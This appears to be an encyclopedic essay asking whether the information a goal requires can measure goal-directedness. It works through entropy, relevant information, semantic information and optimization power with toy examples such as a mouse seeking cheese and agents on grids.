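# Can the information a goal requires measure how goal-directed a system is?

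## Goals, policies and bits: what the question means

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour towards bringing about a particular outcome. Philosophers of biology have disputed the idea since the 1940s, and it now also interests physicists who study living matter, artificial life researchers, and people who want to know what advanced AI systems will pursue. One proposal for measuring it uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The measure is the number of bits about its surroundings that a system must take in to reach an outcome, with more bits meaning a more goal-directed system. Rival proposals measure how far a system shifts outcomes, or how well a supposed goal predicts what the system does. Sceptics reply that all these measures depend on choices the observer makes before calculating anything.

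### Why a grade and not a verdict

Almost everyone would say that a bird has a goal when it hides food in a forest and later comes back for it, and that a rock rolling down a hill has none. People disagree about a thermostat. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace this puzzle to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ask whether the rock and the thermostat have agency (the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal), and to what extent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, hold that a thermostat merely reacts and has no agency, though they concede that some accounts would grant agency to a sufficiently complex one.

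Twentieth-century philosophers looked for a yes-or-no definition of goal-directedness, with necessary and sufficient conditions, but never agreed on one, according to Lee and McShea (2020) in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Their definitions tended to be too broad. Several roughly required that a system return to the same state after being disturbed. A ball in a bowl does this, yet few people want to credit it with a goal. *A Matter of Time* (2026) adds flames and hurricanes as problem cases, and warns that the concept stops distinguishing anything if it applies wherever an observer can pick out a preferred state.

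Lee and McShea instead tried scoring persistence on a scale from 0, for random movement, to 1, for a system that only ever moves towards its goal. They used recorded tracks of the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in a channel where the concentration of an attractant rose steadily towards one end. Over most of the channel the bacteria scored about 0.04, or 52 half-second moves towards the attractant for every 48 away from it. A yes-or-no test would have to group *E. coli*, a standard example of goal-directed behaviour, with either the homing torpedo or drifting dust.

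Grading goal-directedness would let biologists compare species, or one species under different conditions, and look for evolutionary trends. In AI, the reason for measuring it is mostly concern about risk. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, want developers to be able to track how goal-directed their systems are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that competent, compliant behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, because such behaviour can also serve bad aims.

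*Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a survey of intuitions drawn largely from AI alignment research, finds it unlikely that treating goal-directedness as a binary property would be useful. It leaves open whether goal-directedness forms a continuum or only a partial order, in which some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. Measuring goal-directedness in bits assumes that every pair can be ranked.

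### Entropy, mutual information, policy, utility

Entropy measures uncertainty about a quantity before anyone looks at it. If X is the quantity and p(x) the probability that it takes the value x, then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible values and the answer comes in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely options have 2 bits, and eight have 3. Each bit corresponds to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has less entropy, about 0.72 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has none.

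Often a second quantity Y gives a clue to X. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. It is also symmetrical, so umbrellas carry as many bits about the weather as the weather does about umbrellas. The formula therefore doesn't show which one causes the other, or whether the connection is useful to anyone.

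A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses an action in each state it can sense. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy doesn't require a mind, so "heat below 20 degrees, otherwise don't" is a policy. A utility function U represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Expected utility is the average of those numbers over the states that occur and the actions the policy picks. If getting cheese is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0, expected utility is the success rate.

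Coarse-graining means treating several detailed states as one. Formally, it is a function φ that gives those states the same label. Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be at any of eight spots, four to the left of a mouse and four to the right. A φ that keeps only "left" or "right" reduces 3 bits of uncertainty to 1. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use functions of this kind to control which distinctions a system can make about its environment.

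### A mouse and a piece of cheese

In the simplest worked example, from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. S denotes the cheese's side and A denotes the mouse's move.

In the first case, a mouse always goes to the cheese. It moves left half the time and right half the time, so H(A) is 1 bit. The cheese's location determines the move, so H(A|S) is 0. The mutual information I(S;A) is therefore 1 bit.

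A second mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time and the wrong way otherwise. Its moves still split evenly between left and right, because its errors on each side balance out, so H(A) is still 1 bit. But knowing the cheese's position now leaves H(0.8) ≈ 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the move, the same as for a coin weighted 80/20. The cheese's position therefore gives 1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits of information about the move.

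| What the mouse does | Success rate | H(A) | H(A given S) | I(S;A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Picks a side at random | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As a mouse becomes less accurate, information falls faster than success. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time keeps three-fifths of the perfect mouse's advantage over guessing, with little more than a quarter of the information. The random mouse and the mouse that always goes left both have a blind policy, meaning that their actions carry no information about the state of the world.

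When a policy involves no randomness, H(A|S) is zero, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) uses this shortcut for artificial agents. An on/off thermostat has such a policy, so in a room that is too cold half the time it uses 1 bit per reading, as much as the perfect mouse. Awkwardly, a rock that sits on a ridge and is equally likely to tip left or right also uses 1 bit, if the direction of its roll counts as its action.

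### Three quantities in the same unit

The rock on the ridge shows that the proposed measure cannot be mutual information alone. The literature contains at least three different quantities that are measured in bits and easily confused. To distinguish them, we can add to the mouse's world a lamp that is on or off with equal chance, regardless of where the cheese is. The mouse always goes to the cheese, and it squeaks whenever the lamp is on.

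Information used is the mutual information between the world's state and what a given system acts on or does, whether or not the goal needs that information. The world now has four equally likely states and the mouse behaves differently in each, so the mouse uses 2 bits. Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information*, calculated this kind of quantity for simulated agents that searched ten locations for treasure. When an agent searched alone, its moves carried 0.042 bits about where the treasure was. When it could also watch nine others search, its moves carried 0.220 bits, and the share of its visits that hit the treasure rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

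The task minimum is the smallest mutual information between state and action among all policies that reach a given level of success, u:

minimum of I(S;A) over all policies with expected utility of at least u

Salge and Polani call this relevant information, as do Tishby and Polani. Getting the cheese every time requires at least 1 bit, since a mouse that ignored the lamp would do just as well. Getting it 80% of the time requires at least 0.28 bits. The minimum is taken over every possible policy, including ones no mouse has ever followed, so it doesn't depend on what the squeaking mouse does.

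To measure the information a system needs, we again start from an actual system. We scramble part of what it knows about its surroundings, leave its workings alone, and check whether it survives as well as before. The smallest amount we can keep without changing how well it survives is the amount it needs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who defined this quantity, call it semantic information. They measure survival by a viability function, a number for how well a system keeps itself in existence, such as its expected lifetime. If we scramble what the mouse knows about the lamp, it squeaks at the wrong moments but lives just as long. It misses half its meals if we scramble what it knows about the cheese's position, so a mouse that lives on this cheese needs 1 bit. If somebody also fills a bowl for it every evening, so that missing a piece of cheese doesn't shorten its life, it needs 0 bits, although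 it runs to the cheese exactly as before.

For the mouse with the bowl, the information used is 2 bits, the task minimum for perfect success is 1 bit, and the information the mouse needs is 0. The gaps can be far larger. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that holds 1,001 bits about its environment, but only the bit that gives the location of its food affects its viability.

"The information a goal requires" could mean either the task minimum or semantic information, which is the information the system needs. An observer sets the goal for the task minimum by choosing any utility function. The goal for semantic information is always the system's continued existence, though Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist still picks the function that measures it.

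### What to ask of a grade

Researchers have not agreed on what a grade of goal-directedness must do. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* proposes several tests, including that the grade should rise with a system's ability to adapt to changed surroundings. Four requirements are more basic for comparing measures that give a single number.

A grade should describe the system and not only its task. Two mice facing the same choice can behave differently, and a number that is the same for both however they behave measures only the maze. Luck is also part of the circumstances rather than the system. Kagan and colleagues give the example of the best poker player at the table, who may lose because of bad cards without being a worse player.

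A measure of goal-directedness should not shift with an arbitrary choice of goal. Anyone can write down a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what a system did and 0 to everything else, which makes the system count as a perfect maximiser. The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah made this argument about utility functions in general. Abel and colleagues give the examples of a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees, which has the "goal" of 20 degrees, and a rock, which has the "goal" of convincing observers that it is a rock. More sensible goals raise the same difficulty. The mouse may be after cheese, food of any kind, or this particular cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the problem of telling one goal from a finer-grained version of it, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

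A measure of goal-directedness should give the same result however the system is described. If a mouse runs to whichever of the eight spots holds the cheese, an observer who records the exact spot finds that it uses 3 bits, while one who records only left or right finds 1 bit for the same behaviour. The boundary between the system and its surroundings is also a choice, and Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that the same physical system may or may not show goal-directed behaviour depending on what one defines as the agent. Kagan and colleagues object that such views make agency a property of somebody's perspective. It may be more realistic to let the numbers change with the description and require only that the order of the systems stay the same.

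Finally, a grade should distinguish pursuit from avoidance. The mouse that always runs away from the cheese uses 1 bit, the same as the mouse that always runs to it, because mutual information registers only that the moves depend on the cheese. On Lee and McShea's measure, a bacterium that swims steadily away from food is not persistent at all. MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does, gives both mice the maximum score; they suggest adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than random. With the task minimum, the result depends on whether the required utility is a minimum or an exact value. Salge and Polani require a utility of *at least* u, so a success rate of zero requires no bits. *A space of goals* (2021) fixes the average utility at exactly the chosen level, so never getting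 the cheese requires 1 bit, as much as always getting it.

Avoidance can also be a goal. If the cheese is poisoned, the mouse that runs away is behaving sensibly, and the minus sign belongs to the mouse that runs towards the cheese. Anyone assigning the sign therefore has to specify the goal first.

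## The case for counting the information a goal requires

Suppose a mouse's goal is to get the cheese. If the cheese were always on the left, the mouse could get it every time by going left, without looking. It needs to look because the cheese moves. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that can't see succeeds at most half the time in the long run. Any higher success rate requires a minimum amount of information about where the cheese is, however strong or fast the mouse is. This minimum rises with the success rate, reaching 1 bit for a mouse that never misses. With eight equally likely spots, a mouse that can't see succeeds at most one time in eight in the long run, and one that never misses needs 3 bits.

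Many systems reach a regular end state without acquiring information about their surroundings. For example, a thin layer of liquid over a hot plate forms Bénard cells, a pattern of small circulating currents. Kolchinsky and Wolpert class such structures as passive, since they appear whenever the conditions at the edges are right. A bacterium that swims towards food, by contrast, has to sense where the food is more concentrated and act differently in different surroundings, or it would go hungry. On this view, active pursuit differs from passive settling because it depends on acquiring information.

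Acquiring information also takes energy. Van Dijk and Polani (2011) point out in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* that sense organs and brains use a significant part of an animal's energy, in species from blowflies to humans. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the physical minimum: acquiring one bit generally takes at least k_BT ln 2 of work, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. They compare this with the energy a system loses by not knowing which of two places holds a hamburger containing a million joules. If the system has time to visit only one place, lacking that bit loses it half a million joules on average, about 10²⁶ times the minimum work needed to acquire the bit.

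The physical limit is therefore far too low to make any animal limit the information it gathers, so the argument has to rely on the much larger amount of energy that eyes and nerves use. Because they use so much, an organism is unlikely to keep gathering information that does nothing for it. If an organism does gather information, and its success depends on that information, we have some reason to think it is pursuing something. The more bits the goal requires, the harder it is to explain the success by settling or chance.

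Researchers have made the required bits precise in two ways, as the task minimum and as semantic information.

### Relevant information

The first version comes from Polani, Martinetz and Kim (2001), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance*. They started with a utility U(s,a) for each action a in each state s, assumed that an agent picks among the best actions in each state with equal probability, and calculated the mutual information between state and action. The result is zero if one action is best in every state, and it is the full entropy H(S) if every state has its own best action, because the agent then has to tell all the states apart.

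In a 2006 paper, *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues identified two faults in the 2001 definition. A quiz show with two doors, one hiding 100,000 and the other nothing, illustrates one of them. Picking the right door takes 1 bit of information. If the second door hides 99,999 instead, the definition still gives 1 bit, although hardly any contestant would care which door they picked.

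The other fault is that the agent doesn't coordinate its choices across states. Suppose there are two equally likely states. Only action 1 is best in the first, while actions 1 and 2 are equally good in the second. An agent that chooses evenly between them in the second state takes action 1 three-quarters of the time overall, so H(A) is 0.81 bits and H(A|S) is 0.5, which leaves 0.31 bits of mutual information. It could have done just as well using no information by taking action 1 in both states.

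The 2006 definition is the task minimum, the smallest I(S;A) among all policies with an expected utility of at least u. Searching over every policy that does well enough removes both faults. In the second quiz show, a contestant who guesses gets 99,999.5 on average, so that level requires 0 bits. Only the full 100,000 requires 1 bit.

To solve the problem, Polani and colleagues turn the constraint into a price:

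minimise I(S;A) − β E[U(S,A)]

Here E[U(S,A)] is the expected utility, and β is the maximum number of extra bits the policy may use to gain one more unit of it. When β is zero, utility has no effect, and the minimum is a policy that ignores the state S. As β grows without limit, only the policies with the highest expected utility remain, and the solution is whichever of them uses the least information.

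When the mouse has two sides to choose from and getting the cheese has a utility of 1, the solution is for the mouse to move the right way 2^β times for every time it moves the wrong way.

| β | Success rate | Bits required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.68 |
| no limit | 100% | 1 |

Plotting success against bits gives a trade-off curve, and β determines the position on it. Raising success by one percentage point takes about 0.02 more bits at 80% success and about 0.04 more at 94%. The curve shows the fewest bits needed for a given success rate or, equivalently, the highest success rate achievable with a given number of bits.

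Larger problems need a computer. The method is a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which engineers use to find how far they can compress a signal before it becomes too distorted. The program starts from a guess at how often the agent takes each action overall, p(a). It then sets the policy in each state:

π(a|s) = p(a) · 2^(βU(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The original papers use powers of e, which only rescales β.) An action becomes likelier if it has high utility in that state or if the agent already takes it often elsewhere. The second tendency saves information, because an agent that does the same thing in many states needn't distinguish them. The program recalculates p(a) from the new policy and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

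In a sequence of decisions, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later, and so on the policy that the program is still working out. Polani and colleagues therefore alternate the two steps above with value iteration, a standard way of estimating the future reward from each state under a given policy. The algorithm provably finds the best answer for a single decision. For sequences, the combined procedure settled on one solution in every example they tried, but they had no proof that it always would.

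Their main example is a colony of identical cells that can reproduce only once it has grown to 100 cells. At each step, the colony's strategy sets how many cells to commit to growth. The committed cells all double with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise all die, while half of the uncommitted cells die. The best strategy reaches 100 cells 28% of the time, averaged over starting sizes, and requires 4.84 bits of information about the colony's current size. A strategy that succeeds 27% of the time requires only 1.73 bits. With almost no information, the colony still succeeds 20% of the time. The number of bits a goal requires therefore means little without a success rate, since a small drop in that rate can cut the number by more than 60%.

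A second example is more directly relevant to the difference between pursuing and settling. In *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, Polani (2011) placed an agent at random on an 11-by-11 grid, where it could move north, east, south or west. Polani calculated how much the agent must know about its position to take a shortest route to a goal.

We can reproduce the answers by counting cells. With the goal in the centre, 100 of the other 120 cells are in neither the goal's row nor its column. From each of these, two of the four moves are equally good, and narrowing four moves down to two takes 1 bit. The remaining 20 cells are in line with the goal, so only one move is right, and narrowing four moves down to one takes 2 bits. The average is (100 × 1 + 20 × 2)/120, or 1.17 bits per step.

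With the goal in the north-east corner, the agent only needs to go north or east. On 100 cells either move works, so it needs no information. On the 20 cells along the two walls that meet at the goal, it needs 1 bit to pick the right move. The average falls to 20/120, or about 0.17 bits per step.

A blind agent that picks north or east at random still reaches the corner in about 14.5 steps on average, against 10.1 for a shortest route, because the walls funnel it there. A blind agent looking for the centre can only wander, and takes about 205 steps instead of 5.5. This is good evidence for the proposal, because the required information is close to zero when the surroundings bring about the outcome by themselves, and rises when the agent has to steer.

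Another of Polani's experiments complicates the evidence. The goal stayed in the corner, but the effect of each of the four actions now varied from cell to cell, so "north" might move the agent west from one cell and south from the next. The shortest routes did not change, and an onlooker would have seen the same behavior. But the information required rose from 0.17 bits to more than 1.1 bits per step, because the agent now had to know where it was to know what its actions would do.

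The result for a ball in a bowl, a problem case for older definitions of goal-directedness, also depends on how its actions are described. If the ball can "roll left" or "roll right", getting to the bottom from either side takes 1 bit of information. If its only action is "give way to gravity", it takes none. The second description is surely more natural, but relevant information separates the ball from the bacterium only after someone has decided what counts as an action.

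### From one decision to a whole journey

Relevant information is an average per decision. Tishby and Polani extended it to everything that an agent will do from now on, in a quantity they call information-to-go, by analogy with the future reward or "value-to-go" of ordinary decision theory. It is the number of bits that it takes to specify the future states and actions, compared with a prior guess that treats each step as independent of the others. If action a in state s leads to state s′, where the agent takes action a′, the step contributes

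log₂ [p(s′|s,a) / p̂(s′)] + log₂ [π(a′|s′) / π̂(a′)]

The first term measures how far the world's response departs from the prior guess p̂, which Tishby and Polani take to be uniform over states. The second term, which they call decision complexity, compares the agent's choice in the current state with how often it takes that action overall. The information-to-go from any point is the expected contribution of the next step plus the information-to-go from wherever that step leads. Future reward follows the same kind of equation, so a computer can find the best balance between information and reward by repeating one calculation.

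Tishby and Polani tried this on a maze in which each step reduced the reward by one unit. When β was small, the agent used little information, wandered almost at random and reached the goal late. With larger values, its routes were less random and shorter. Where several routes were equally short, the program selected the one that required the least information. An ordinary planning algorithm doesn't take information into account when choosing among such routes.

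Information-to-go has a drawback as a measure of the agent, because its first term describes the environment. On a 121-cell grid where every move works as intended, that term is log₂ 121, or 6.9 bits, at every step under a uniform prior, whatever the agent does. Tishby and Polani intended this, since they wanted to measure the information that the agent and its environment process together.

Later work by Van Dijk and Polani counts only the information that the agent itself takes in, added up over the rest of its journey, so an easy stretch later can make up for a hard decision now. A walker might take a longer, well-trodden path to avoid having to pick a route through dense forest. *A space of goals* uses a similar total, Decision Information, for the journey from a given start to a goal.

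### A cost of behaviour

These researchers treat the amount of information a goal requires as a burden on the agent, and none of them offers it as a measure of goal-directedness. Tishby and Polani write about the burden of processing information, and Polani about a "cognitive burden" that the body and the surroundings can relieve. Van Dijk and Polani describe relevant information as a fixed property of the task and of the way agent and environment interact. All of them suspect that organisms try to limit how much information they process, and will accept slightly worse results if these require much less processing.

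Evolution may favour animals that get by on little information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more bits mean more goal-directedness. Grading animals by the information they use would rank a wasteful animal above an equally successful efficient one. Grading them by the minimum information the task requires avoids this, because wasted bits don't count towards that minimum.

The information a goal requires can measure how goal-directed a system is only if we add the premise that a system which reliably reaches an informationally demanding goal is more goal-directed than one which reliably reaches an easy goal. This is plausible when we compare the agent that finds the centre of the grid with the one that drifts into the corner. It is less plausible for two equally persistent animals, one of which happens to live where food is easy to find. The premise is part of the proposal,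 and the work on relevant information has not established it.

### Survival as the goal

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to supplying a utility function from outside the system. They argue that when a scientist picks the goal, information that helps the system reach it has meaning for the scientist, but not necessarily for the system. They also reject the common biological answer, which finds the goal in evolutionary history. On that account, a frog's response to small black dots is about flies because catching flies helped its ancestors survive. This account can't cover anything that natural selection didn't produce, such as a synthetic organism, and it makes the meaning of a system's present state depend on its past.

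They start instead from self-maintenance. Something that has to keep itself going has at least one goal that nobody assigned to it. Their definition of semantic information, the information a system needs, applies to any physical system once the scientist has chosen its boundary, a timescale and starting conditions.

**Viability.** The first step is to measure how well the system is maintaining its existence at the end of the chosen time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, so a system counts as more viable when its probability is concentrated on a small set of states. They use this measure because very few of a system's possible arrangements are living ones, so if its probability is spread over many arrangements, almost none of it can fall on those. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of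 around 2^46,000,000.

On this argument, a system needs low entropy to survive, but that isn't enough, because the system could be concentrated in a few states in which it isn't alive. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that a system remains the same thing, since, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert observe, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. The probability that the system is in one of its living states would be a more direct measure, but nobody can list those states for a real bacterium.

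Next, we scramble all the starting correlations between the system and its environment, while leaving each of them as it was. In symbols, we replace the joint starting probabilities p(x,y) with the product p(x)p(y), where x is the state of the system and y the state of the environment. We then let the original and scrambled versions run and compare the system's viability at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the difference the value of information and illustrate it with three thought experiments.

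- Take rocks lying in fields, and swap them between fields. After a year they are no likelier to have crumbled into dust than if we had left them alone, so the information has almost no value.
- Take hurricanes over the summer Caribbean, and move each to different surroundings that also have warm sea and cool air. An hour later they are about as intact as they would have been, so again the value is low.
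- Take birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where, and put them in random surroundings. Over a year more of them die, because they can't find their food. The value is high.

The hurricane is the most useful of the three examples. Unlike an inert rock, it keeps its shape only because energy flows through it from the warm sea to the cold air, so a measure based on energy use or distance from equilibrium would group it with living things. A measure based on the information a goal requires groups it with the rock, provided that the swaps are limited to places where a hurricane could form.

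The scrambling test also resolves two of the earlier awkward cases. A rock on a ridge used 1 bit if we counted the direction of its roll as an action, but it needs no information because it lasts as long whichever way it rolls. The ball in the bowl also needs none, and the test doesn't require us to decide first what the ball's actions are.

The value of information doesn't show which bits matter. To find out, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble selectively, using a coarse-graining function φ that assigns a label to each state of the environment. They replace p(x|y), the original probability of system state x given environment state y, with p(x|φ(y)), so that the system's state depends on the environment only through the label. Nothing changes if φ gives every state its own label, while giving all states the same label produces the full scrambling described above.

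Each choice of φ preserves a certain number of bits and leads to a certain viability. For every number of bits R, we can look for the φ that preserves R bits and leaves the system best off:

D(R) = highest viability at the end, over all φ that preserve R bits

This is the information/viability curve. It resembles the trade-off curve for relevant information, with survival in place of utility. But relevant information involves comparing all possible policies, while here the system's workings stay the same and only the quality of its information changes.

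The optimal intervention is the scrambling that preserves the fewest bits while leaving the system's viability unchanged. The number of bits it preserves is the amount of semantic information. Any further scrambling would change the system's viability. Dividing the amount of semantic information by the total information the system started with gives its semantic efficiency, which runs from 0 to 1. When several interventions are optimal, the system has spare information. For example, it may have information about two equally good sources of food but time to reach only one.

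The definition also avoids a weakness of mutual information, which is symmetric. A bacterium can have semantic information about the nutrients around it, but the nutrients have none about the bacterium, because the definition considers only the bacterium's survival.

**Stored and observed information.** So far the system has had its information from the start, like the bird with its remembered hiding places. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this stored semantic information. A bacterium that keeps sampling the water as it swims gets its information along the way. To capture this second kind, observed semantic information, they use transfer entropy:

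I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t)

The flow of information from environment to system is the information that the environment's present state carries about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state reveals. This is summed over all time steps. The flow is then scrambled at each step, while the starting conditions are left unchanged.

Suppose food is in one of two places, and a system starts with no information about which, but observes the food's location during the first step. It therefore has no stored semantic information. If we scramble the flow of information so that it observes one place or the other at random, it goes to the wrong place half the time and does worse as a result, so it has 1 bit of observed semantic information. Observed information is closer to what most people mean by steering, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert work out their main numerical example and their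 comparison of costs with benefits only for stored information.

### The five-cell food-seeker

In the example, the world is a row of five cells, and the food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in cell 3, knowing exactly where the food is. At each time step it moves towards where it believes the food is, and it eats if it comes within one cell of the food. If it goes five steps without eating, it dies, meaning it enters a state with 100 bits of internal entropy and practically no way out. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure its viability after five steps.

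The agent begins with log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about its world. Some of this is useless to it. If the food is in cell 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once without going anywhere, so it makes no difference which of the three cells it is. The agent only has to distinguish three cases: food in cell 1, food in cells 2 to 4, and food in cell 5. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and their entropy is

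(1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) + (1/5) log₂ 5 = 0.46 + 0.44 + 0.46 ≈ 1.37 bits

Merging any more cells would sometimes send the agent to the wrong end of the row. The amount of semantic information is therefore 1.37 bits, and the semantic efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

The value of the information is about 22.1 bits, most of which comes from the risk of starvation. If we scramble everything, the agent heads for a random cell. It misses the food only when the food is at one end of the row (a probability of 2/5) and the agent's supposed target is not one of the two cells at that end (3/5). It therefore starves in 6 cases out of 25, or 24%. Each death adds 100 bits of entropy, so starvation raises the average entropy by roughly 24 bits. The full calculation, which gives the 22.1 figure, also includes the uncertainty about where the agent ends up and how well fed it is.

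Finally, Kolchinsky and Wolpert divide the value by the number of bits that the agent held at the start, which gives a "thermodynamic multiplier" of 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5. Acquiring a bit takes at least as much work as lowering the system's entropy by one bit, so a multiplier above 1 means that the information is worth more than the minimum work needed to acquire it. They don't claim that the agent does exactly this minimum work, since acquiring the information could take more, or something other than the agent could do the work.

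### Which number is the grade?

Unlike the researchers who study relevant information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose a grade. They suggest that the more semantic information something has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent, and that a high level is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient. They use the word "agency" rather than "goal-directedness", but by an autonomous agent they mean something that actively maintains itself, so the grade at least measures directedness towards survival.

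They leave open which of their measures would identify agents best, and name the value of information, the amount of semantic information and the thermodynamic multiplier as candidates. The choice matters because these measures can disagree about how two systems compare. In their example, a system has 1,001 bits of information about its environment, but only the one bit that gives the location of its food affects its survival. A second system that held only that bit would need the same amount of information, and the bit would be worth the same to it. Yet the first system's multiplier would be 1,001 times smaller, because it holds so much more information in total. This seems wrong as a measure of agency, since having extra information that doesn't affect its survival doesn't make a system less goal-directed.

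The value of information depends heavily on what is at stake. If death in the five-cell world meant 200 bits of entropy instead of 100, the value would roughly double, but the agent would behave exactly as before and the amount of semantic information would stay at 1.37 bits. The amount of semantic information is the only one of the three measures that counts the bits a system needs, so it fits the original proposal best. But unlike the other two, it cannot be negative, so an agent that used the same knowledge to move away from its food would also score 1.37 bits.

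## The case for measuring the effect on outcomes

The number of bits of information a system needs doesn't show whether it achieves its goal. On a rival view, a system is goal-directed only to the extent that it brings about an outcome that would otherwise have been unlikely, whatever it senses along the way.

On Polani's 11-by-11 grid, the blind agent that picks north or east at random always ends up in the north-east corner, whichever cell it starts on. An agent that knows its position walks to the centre from any cell. Both agents reduce 121 possible positions to one, so anyone who cares only about where they end up has no reason to grade them differently.

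The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the appeal of this view with a drive to the airport. A passenger who doesn't know the city can't predict a single turn their local friend will take, but can predict that they will get to the airport. The outcome a goal-directed system reaches is often easier to predict than its steps, which makes the outcome a natural thing to measure.

### How improbable was the result?

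Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a preference order, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a measure that gives each outcome a weight. In the simplest case every outcome has the same weight, and measuring just means counting. The optimization power of reaching outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as x)

Suppose a gardener has ten beds and plants each with either roses or beans, which allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, layouts. If the garden ends up with the gardener's favourite layout, the result scores 10 bits, because only 1 in 1,024 layouts is that good. The fourth-best layout scores 8 bits, because 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256, are at least as good. The worst scores 0, because every layout is at least as good. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, so a one-in-a-million result scores about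 20 bits.

The share is also the probability that a random draw would do at least as well, so the score depends on how we define the random draw. If a previous owner had already planted nine of the beds exactly as the gardener wanted, leaving only the tenth open, chance would produce the favourite layout half the time, and the same finished garden would score 1 bit. This assumption about what would happen without the system is called the baseline.

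For the mouse with two possible cheese locations, the natural baseline is a coin toss. Getting the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0, so a mouse's average score equals its success rate. The mouse that never misses averages 1 bit, the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time averages 0.8, and the mouse that always runs away averages 0. Optimization power therefore distinguishes pursuit from avoidance, which mutual information can't do. However, the two blind mice average half a bit each, even though they do no better than the baseline.

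A system can also score well by luck. A mouse that always goes left scores the full bit on a day when the cheese is on the left. Samengo, who also identifies goal-directed behaviour with many starting states ending in few, points out that one successful trip doesn't show that a car is self-driving. To show that, someone has to vary the starting point and the traffic. Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that something was optimizing, because the result would be surprising otherwise. A commenter on the essay replied that the evidence also depends on what an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was present.

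Other commenters objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things, and that the score doesn't account for how many attempts a system made. Yudkowsky answered that he never meant raw bits of optimization power to equal intelligence, which also requires efficiency and success in many domains. That answer doesn't help much with goal-directedness, because if two people want a house equally badly and work equally hard for it, the richer one will probably score higher.

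### Difficulty or value

Optimization power uses only the order of the outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. *Optimisation measures* (2023) gives a case with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. One action always produces the middle outcome, which is worth 3 and scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. Another produces the best outcome half the time and the worst the other half. It is worth less on average, at 2, but scores higher, at half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits.

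One response is to build the values into the measure. *Optimisation measures* lists six conditions that such a measure might meet. The score should vary smoothly, and it shouldn't change if someone rescales the utilities or adds a constant to all of them. It should be zero when expected utility hasn't changed, rise whenever expected utility rises, and be an average of the scores for single outcomes. The essay proves that any measure meeting all six is just expected utility with a different zero point and scale, so converting it to bits would add nothing.

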